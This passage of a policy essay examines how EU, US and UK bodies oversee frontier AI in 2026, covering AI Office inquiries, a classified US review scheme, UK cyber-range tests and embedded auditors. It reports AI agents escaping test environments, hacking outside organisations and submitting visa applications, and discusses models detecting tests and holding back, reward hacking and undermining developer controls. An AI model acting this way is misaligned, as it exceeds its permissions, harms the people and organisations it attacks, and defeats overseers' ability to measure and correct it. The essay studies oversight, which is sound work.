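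The AI Office is also small. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe before the new powers took effect, reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, as at Britain's AI Security Institute, which would otherwise attract the best candidates. The office may need fewer staff because it has few companies to watch. The drafters expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to only 5 to 15 developers, although they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU is also expanding the office. The Commission can hire outside experts too, though Christoph doubts that there are enough of them. It must also consider any contract that an expert has had with a developer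 in the previous 12 months, and many of the people who know frontier models best have worked with the companies that make them.

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a company that wants European customers has good reason to cooperate. But the Commission cannot make a developer in California stop training a model there, and a developer can avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. Foreign governments can also limit what the Commission can examine. The Code lets companies cut material from a model report if their own country's national security laws require it. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government blocked non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. A similar order could keep European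 inspectors from testing a model.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. This was the first test of the Commission's new powers. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies on July 31, two days before those powers began.

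The Commission sent its first formal requests for information by early September. It did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers had received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In October, she said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

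The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). They said the Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

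The public therefore knows that the Commission has asked questions and roughly what they were about, but not what the companies answered. If the Commission drops the matter, outsiders will have little basis for judging whether that was the right decision.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The companies may have a good legal defence, because both companies' models broke out during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A separate article excludes such research from the whole Act, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Several lawyers have therefore argued that the Act does not apply.

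Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report gives the opposing view, that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view because it requires companies to address risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. But the article applies only to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of these appears to exclude a model still in development. The Code doesn't resolve the question, because it calls for risk management throughout a model's life but adopts the Act's definitions, including this one.

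The Commission's case is stronger in two situations. The exemption covers only models that are not yet on the market, so it would not protect a company that lost control of a model it was already selling. It also may not cover a company's everyday use of an unreleased model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market once its developer uses it in a system of its own. Purely internal uses are excepted, but not for models with systemic risk. On this reading, a developer that used an unreleased model to write its software would have to follow the rules, while one that was only testing the same model might not.

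OpenAI seems to have the better defence, because Mills attributed the Hugging Face break-in to unreleased models. Anthropic's position depends on which of its models were already on sale when they broke out. If the companies' reading prevails, a developer could lose control of a model in a test and not have to file an incident report with the AI Office, even if the model had attacked a European company.

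## The White House: classified review before release

In Europe, a developer may be able to avoid the rules until its model is on the market. The White House wants to examine the most capable models before release, but no law compels companies to cooperate. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to show the government any model with strong hacking abilities before they give it to outside users. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can impose duties on private companies only where an existing law allows it.

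### The order, step by step

The order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives three cabinet members 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury secretary; the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. They need only consult the Commerce Department, home of the civilian testing centre then called CAISI.

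Their first task is to develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, after consultation with other officials. Read strictly, that phrase refers only to the threshold, but the order names nobody else to decide whether a particular model has reached it, so the director probably does that too. If so, the NSA would help to develop the benchmark, set the threshold and decide which models reach it.

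Few organisations are better qualified to judge these models than the NSA, which breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work. It may also want to use the models for that work. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators, describes both the order and the memorandum.

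California and the EU identify the most capable models mainly by the computing power used to train them, which a company can calculate for itself. The order uses measured ability, which is a better guide to danger. It would cover a small model that was very good at hacking but not a huge one that was bad at it. But the threshold is secret, so a company has to ask the government whether its model meets it. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

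Suppose a company has built a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and plans to give it to a group of banks and power companies on October 1. Under the order, the review could go like this:

1. During development, the company asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the company gives officials access for up to 30 days before the planned date, so from September 1 at the earliest. Confidentiality rules protect the company's secrets.
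3. The company and the government together choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.
4. On October 1, the partners start using the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, ideally before criminals have anything as good.

This head start for defenders is probably the order's main contribution to safety. Other parts of the order support it by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, and by setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

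The 30-day period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as a preview before public release. The order sets no timetable for public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave officials access for one afternoon would still comply. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, suggests a minimum period for outside evaluators. The order doesn't require officials to tell anyone, including the company, what they find, and it sets no consequence for an alarming result.

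The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An agency therefore cannot cite that section as its authority to block a model, though it can still use any powers it has from other sources. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that thought officials were treating the voluntary review as compulsory would have to sue under some other law.

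The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer refuses to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become a target for hackers. The order also deals with only one kind of catastrophic risk. A model would not be covered just because it could help someone design a pathogen or tended to evade its developer's control. The 30-day period never begins for a model that a company uses internally and never gives to partners.

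### What happened after the order

Within seven weeks, reports suggested that the scheme had become less voluntary than its text. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a July 17 CNBC story in which two unnamed sources said the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had previously chosen who could use Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies' lists of partners now reportedly needed government approval. The White House said that participation was voluntary. The order provides for companies and the government to choose partners together, so the dispute is over whether a company can go ahead when officials object.

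The evidence for a separate intervention is firmer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and treats this as a different approach from the order's. The suspension may be the June restriction on foreign users of Mythos and Fable that CSIS described.

The administration finished its framework for the voluntary reviews by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. A White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not.

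The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to overseers abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies' consent, which a company might withhold if Washington objected. In Europe, a developer could face an American restriction and a conflicting legal demand from the Commission.

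### Is it licensing in practice?

Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". The argument is that a company in effect needs a licence if it can't release a model without the government's agreement, whatever the official documents call the process. Even if officials make no threats, a company thinking of declining a "voluntary" review has to consider what else the government could do to it. The government is a large customer for AI, controls exports of sensitive technology, and has already made one leading developer suspend a model.

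The public evidence supports only part of this argument. CNBC's story was about the early access to models like Mythos that companies were giving selected partners. The government may be licensing that access, though the White House disputes that approval is compulsory. The suspension of Anthropic's model shows that the government can go further and stop people from using a model, but the suspension did not come from the order. Neither case shows officials reviewing a model under the framework and then forbidding its release to the public.

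Informal control is faster than a licensing law, but a licensing law would normally specify who decides, on what grounds and by what date, and how a company can appeal. The MONITOR Act, a bill before the Senate, would require official approval before release. The European Commission must hear a company's reply before fining it, whereas a company that fails an informal review may get neither reasons nor a hearing. The public may never find out that the review took place.

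### Should the standard be secret?

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good ones. Realistic hacking tests can reveal weaknesses in real systems, or methods that the NSA uses. If the government published its thresholds, a foreign intelligence service could work out which models the United States considered most dangerous and try to steal them.

The other reason is that companies could train their models to do badly on the test. Suppose a model becomes covered when it completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks. A developer that knew the tasks and wanted to avoid a review could train its model to fail some of them, so that it scored 55 but was just as capable of attacking a real network. A developer that knew only the threshold could still train its model to do slightly worse on hacking tasks in general, but would find it harder to hit the right score without damaging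 the product.

These arguments are strongest for the test questions and much weaker for the rest of the scheme. Just as examination boards publish a syllabus but keep the questions secret, the government could publish a general description of the abilities that count, the name of the official who decides, the length of the review and what happens to a model that causes alarm. None of this would be much use to a hacker. The White House chose not to classify the framework, which makes it hard to argue that publishing it would endanger national security.

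Keeping the framework from the public also does little to stop companies from gaming it, because three of the companies most likely to undergo review have already seen a draft. They may not have seen the classified tests, but they know more about the process than any independent researcher who might criticise it.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House had previewed the framework with selected companies in August and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that secrecy protects the biggest companies while everyone else has to work without knowing the rules. A large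 developer that knows the rules can plan for a month of review, while a small one may discover shortly before a launch that officials or customers expect one. Excluding open-source developers is also bad for safety. They publish their weights for anyone to download and can't recall them, so a review before release matters more for their models than for anyone else's.

As with the EU's AI Office, outsiders can't check the government's work. Here they can't even tell whether the tests measure the right abilities or whether the threshold is too high. Congress can ask for classified briefings, which would help, but few of the academic and commercial specialists most likely to find a mistake in the tests would attend.

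A secret threshold could also serve political ends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower AI development, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a "MAGA bogeyman". If officials held back an Anthropic model and approved an equally capable one from a rival, outsiders could not check either decision against the threshold. There is no public proof that this has happened. But an administration that had treated every company fairly would also struggle to prove it, so publishing the threshold would protect honest officials too.

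The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, has proposed independent assessors and published criteria. The test questions could remain secret, because assessors with security clearances could run classified tests and judge the results against the published criteria. The NSA would then no longer be judging alone. However, officials could ignore the assessors' findings, and a company could still refuse to take part.

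### The September accord

On September 29, after a summer in which several companies' models had broken into outside systems, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The six executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU's Code, are not among the six companies.

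Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four "layers" that each company agreed to put in place:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
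- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers more dangers than the June order. Its controls must address biological and chemical threats as well as cyber ones, and they apply during training, when some of the summer's break-ins would have been easiest to prevent. The accord also gives an outside body a role at companies that might not otherwise have hired one. The usefulness of the audits will depend on how much access the auditors get and how independent they are of the companies that pay them.

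The main weakness is that auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to send their findings to the government or publish them. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed and the board did nothing, regulators and the public might not find out.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". They note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had promised to. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told them that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought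 the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including work on safety.

The signatories left room for regulation. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the accord's concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", Basu reports, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord could serve as the outline of a law if Amodei is right, or become a reason not to pass one if Congress takes Sacks's view.

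### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Five days later, Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Bessent's department also helps run the classified reviews, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so the same few officials have influence over both the task force and the reviews.

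Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in the first half of February 2027. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal story that one of the task force's aims is to prevent overregulation. The task force could still turn out to be strict, but with that aim it is unlikely to begin by asking for new legal powers.

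An incident at Anthropic prompted the force's first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model in testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October, the force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord's four layers include no such flow of information from companies to the government.

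The accord set no dates. On December 3, the force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has pledged | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
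| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether anyone outside learns the result |

Outsiders can check whether a company has announced a roadmap by December 31, and a reporter can ask for the name of its auditor. These checks don't show how good the work is, because a company could meet every deadline with a weak standard, a small team and an auditor who had barely started.

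All five pledges are voluntary. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding". *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House said companies "will aim" to meet the measures, and that there are no clear penalties for missing a date. A company that missed one would not be fined, but it would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger.

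Lying about a deadline would be riskier than missing it. Announcing a nonexistent audit could break SB 53's ban on false statements, and a large developer that wrote its pledges into its safety framework might have to keep them. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. He could argue that a publicly announced safety audit was a promise to customers. That use of the commission's powers would be untested, and an administration that has praised self-policing would have to decide to punish a company for failing at it.

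## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

The White House set up classified reviews in June 2026, and nothing from them is made public. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from some of the same companies and publishes results. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, also published test reports but had stopped by August.

### How a state institute tests a model

The British institute relies on companies' cooperation, so before a test the two sides must agree on which version of the model the testers will get, whether its safeguards will be on, how long the testers will have and what they may publish. These terms limit what the test can show. If the safeguards are on, the model may refuse a hacking task, and the testers will learn how well the safeguards work but not what the model could do without them. Testing with the safeguards off shows what a thief who had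 copied the weights could do, but little about the risk from ordinary customers.

The institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, combined benchmarks, cyber ranges and safeguard assessments, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Benchmarks are scored sets of separate tasks. Cyber ranges are whole simulated networks that the model has to break into. Safeguard assessments check how well a model's protections hold up against people trying to get forbidden help.

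The institute began building its own cyber ranges because simpler tests missed too much. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute had been adapting public "capture the flag" contests, in which a player hunts for hidden text in a vulnerable system. These contests are simpler than real attacks and rarely include defenders' monitoring tools. A range can have several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software, so a model has to plan a long attack and recover from its mistakes.

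To learn the test results, everyone outside the company and the government depends on what the institute publishes. A company that gives an institute access to an unreleased model will usually want some say over what is published, and an institute that ignored the company's wishes might not get access to the next model.

### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, the institute published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The range took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the institute had planted a weak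 route for models to find. Zero Energy had none, so the testers did not know beforehand whether a model could get in.

The institute tested three OpenAI models without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
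| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs is good evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve. The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, something the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The best result in April was much weaker. Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, a small, weakly defended network, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The institute had estimated that the same attack would take people about 20 hours.

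Zero Energy was easier than a real company's network in some ways. It had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the result does not show that the models could avoid detection. It was also smaller than most corporate networks, which gave an attacker less to navigate but fewer ways in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute misconfigured the network, giving the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold.

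### What publication let outsiders judge

OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can, in OpenAI's words, "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. The institute concluded that its results supported the rating, particularly on the second criterion.

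Outside readers can check that conclusion only because the institute published more than a verdict. The setup error makes "end-to-end" debatable, because the models did not have to gain their first foothold in the network. In the next version of the range, the institute plans to separate that step from the rest of the attack by having one starting point outside the network and another inside.

The published details also corrected some of the coverage. Thesis9 points out that some reports contrasted the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months people spent on the range. Those people were building the network, not attacking it, so the two times do not compare AI hackers with human ones.

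Defenders could use the result without settling any of this. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that advances in frontier models change the risks for all organisations. A bank with no access to OpenAI's internal tests now had government evidence that an attack on a hardened network might cost a few hundred dollars.

The results are much less useful for judging whether OpenAI should have released GPT-6.2 Astra, which depends partly on safeguards that the test left out. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one in a series of ten would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are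 not independent, and OpenAI also monitors users and places tighter limits on risky accounts, so the true figure could be much lower. A published government test of the safeguards would be more useful to the public than another test of the model without them.

Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy ran from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published the model's system card on November 17, and the institute published its own account two weeks later, when customers were already using the model. That was too late for the published findings to influence the release, but private results may have made a difference, since OpenAI told The Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards before launch.

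### Money, staff and legal powers

CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That puts the British budget at around $80 million.

| | AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce Department |
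| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Leader | Chief executive, Henry de Zoete | Acting director, who also runs its parent institute |
| Can compel a company to submit a model | No | No |
| Can stop a release | No | No |
| Publishes test results | Yes | Stopped by August 2026 |

Running a model is a small part of the expense. At the median cost, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000, which even CAISSI could afford. The five months of specialist work on the range is much harder to fund, and the specialists could earn far more at the companies whose models they test. CAISSI, which the AP calls "tiny", has been losing staff.

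More money would not give either institute the European Commission's power to demand access to a model. An institute can also depend on companies for political support. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want a stronger tester, but a centre that needs companies to lobby for its budget has another reason to stay on good terms with them.

### CAISSI and the White House

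When CAISSI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. Under Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and dropping the word "safety" suggested a new mission. The later change to CAISSI is weaker evidence of a new mission, because Trump wanted every agency to use the term "super intelligence".

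In April 2026, the centre got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the post permanently since.

In October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the same story, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. On November 8, the AP quoted two former government officials as saying that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

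Both stories rely on unnamed sources, but they support the same conclusion. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. Neither point addresses who can change or withhold the centre's findings.

Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise the centre's work, or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, because a small centre without a permanent head is easy to ignore, and the White House has shown that it can get a company to suspend a model. But CAISSI could brief the White House and still publish its results, so its silence since the summer is more worrying than the reporting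 line. If officials softened a finding, the public would have no earlier version to compare it with, and an informal arrangement may leave no record of who asked for the change.

The British institute is also part of a ministry, so ministers could pressure it too. The Zero Energy results are weak evidence of how it would respond, because they agreed with what OpenAI had already announced. Its handling of its own accident is better evidence. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published a week later, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute thus published findings that embarrassed both itself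 and two companies whose cooperation it needs.

### Can an institute judge a system it does not fully understand?

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight assumes an overseer can evaluate what it oversees, and that this becomes less true as AI systems grow more capable. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a statistician who saw it could check it. Rost thinks disclosure is not enough for frontier models, even with full access to their weights and training logs, because the models can detect a test and change their behaviour.

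Rost presents the wider pattern as a hypothesis. It is based on one person's ratings of six arrangements, and those ratings cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. CAISI's recent history fits the second explanation better, since more capable AI did not cause it to lose its directors or stop publishing.

Zero Energy partly answers Rost. The testers needed a realistic network and a clear definition of success, but they did not need to know how GPT-6.2 Astra worked, just as someone running a crash test does not need to know how to design a car. The model also could not have faked a break-in. If it had recognised the test and held back, its score would have understated its ability, which is one reason to accept the institute's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

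A failure is much harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, but the institute says it might have done so with more time, more computing power or different instructions. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to solve it. The length of a test matters more as models learn to work for longer. A model that needed a week would have looked harmless in a four-day test, even though a criminal could let it run for the full week.

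A model's ability to recognise tests causes the most trouble when testers want to learn how it will choose to behave. A model that acts well because it recognises a test may act differently afterwards, and no number of good results can rule this out. Testers also cannot safely let a model help somebody carry out a whole biological attack, so they have to judge the danger from questions and partial tasks.

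The institute has also underestimated how quickly models would improve. De Zoete wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress caught the institute off guard. Testers can still use a range that every new model solves to compare the models' speed and cost, but not to measure how much harder a target the best model could attack. In July, the institute had also misjudged what its agents might do with an open internet connection. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests for about two months. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations.

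### What would improve the tests

Better access would help testers most in interpreting a model's failures on tests. With more time and a copy of the model they could train further, testers could give it practice on similar tasks. A sudden jump in its score might mean it had been holding back, though it might also have learned something new. Access to training records would show whether the company had trained the model on questions like those in the test. But none of this would reliably show how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

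Publishing methods would let other specialists find mistakes like the one in Zero Energy's setup and check whether two models had faced the same conditions. The institute would still have to withhold some details to stop companies from gaming the test. It has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody can yet use the range to compare them with Anthropic's or Google's. It expects to test other companies' models.

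AI can also help testers keep up. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to search a copy of its research platform for weaknesses. The search found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Testers could use models the same way to look for errors in a new range, provided people checked the findings and did not rely on a single company's models.

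A second test can correct the impression left by the first. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models appear to go from complete failure with GPT-5.6 Sol to complete success with GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports a large but less dramatic improvement on the firm's own set of 226 challenges, from 34 solved to 86. GPT-6 Astra still failed more than half. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, so the second assessment also needed the company's cooperation.

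## Outside auditors working inside AI companies

Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release, too late to see how the model had behaved during training. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let private evaluators work inside their offices, where they can study models in training and models that only employees use. Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, argues for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on the company as on the model. For example, the company's monitoring may not cover every place where the model runs.

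### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman soon pledged the same for OpenAI. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that had also investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

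Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish.

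A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement is narrower in scope than METR's arrangement at Anthropic. OpenAI can redact confidential information from what the assessors publish and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders may see | Who chooses the questions | Special limits on publication |
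|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk team can see | METR has mostly started from claims in Anthropic's risk reports | Redactions, but no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; some staff | The agreement lists four claims to check | Staff remarks need confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR, within that run | None known beyond OpenAI's general terms |
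| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and their records | The agreement covers OpenAI's alignment tests; OpenAI decides on any further access | No results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | The agreement covers monitoring and debugging of training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, which can teach it to pursue the reward in ways its developer did not intend. METR will check that training run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed.

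Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will check whether training rewarded models for undermining their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports.

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer said that OpenAI's monitors miss a certain kind of internal task. The rule keeps hearsay out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI withhold an inconvenient fact that Apollo has no other way to prove. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

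Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most serious restriction, which is that the nonprofit research lab cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception. It will see at least one internal-only model, as well as models' raw chains of thought, the working notes they write before answering. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on a released model but failed on a more capable unreleased one, the public would learn only that they worked on the released model. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

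Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four choices but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, which is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing.

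### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

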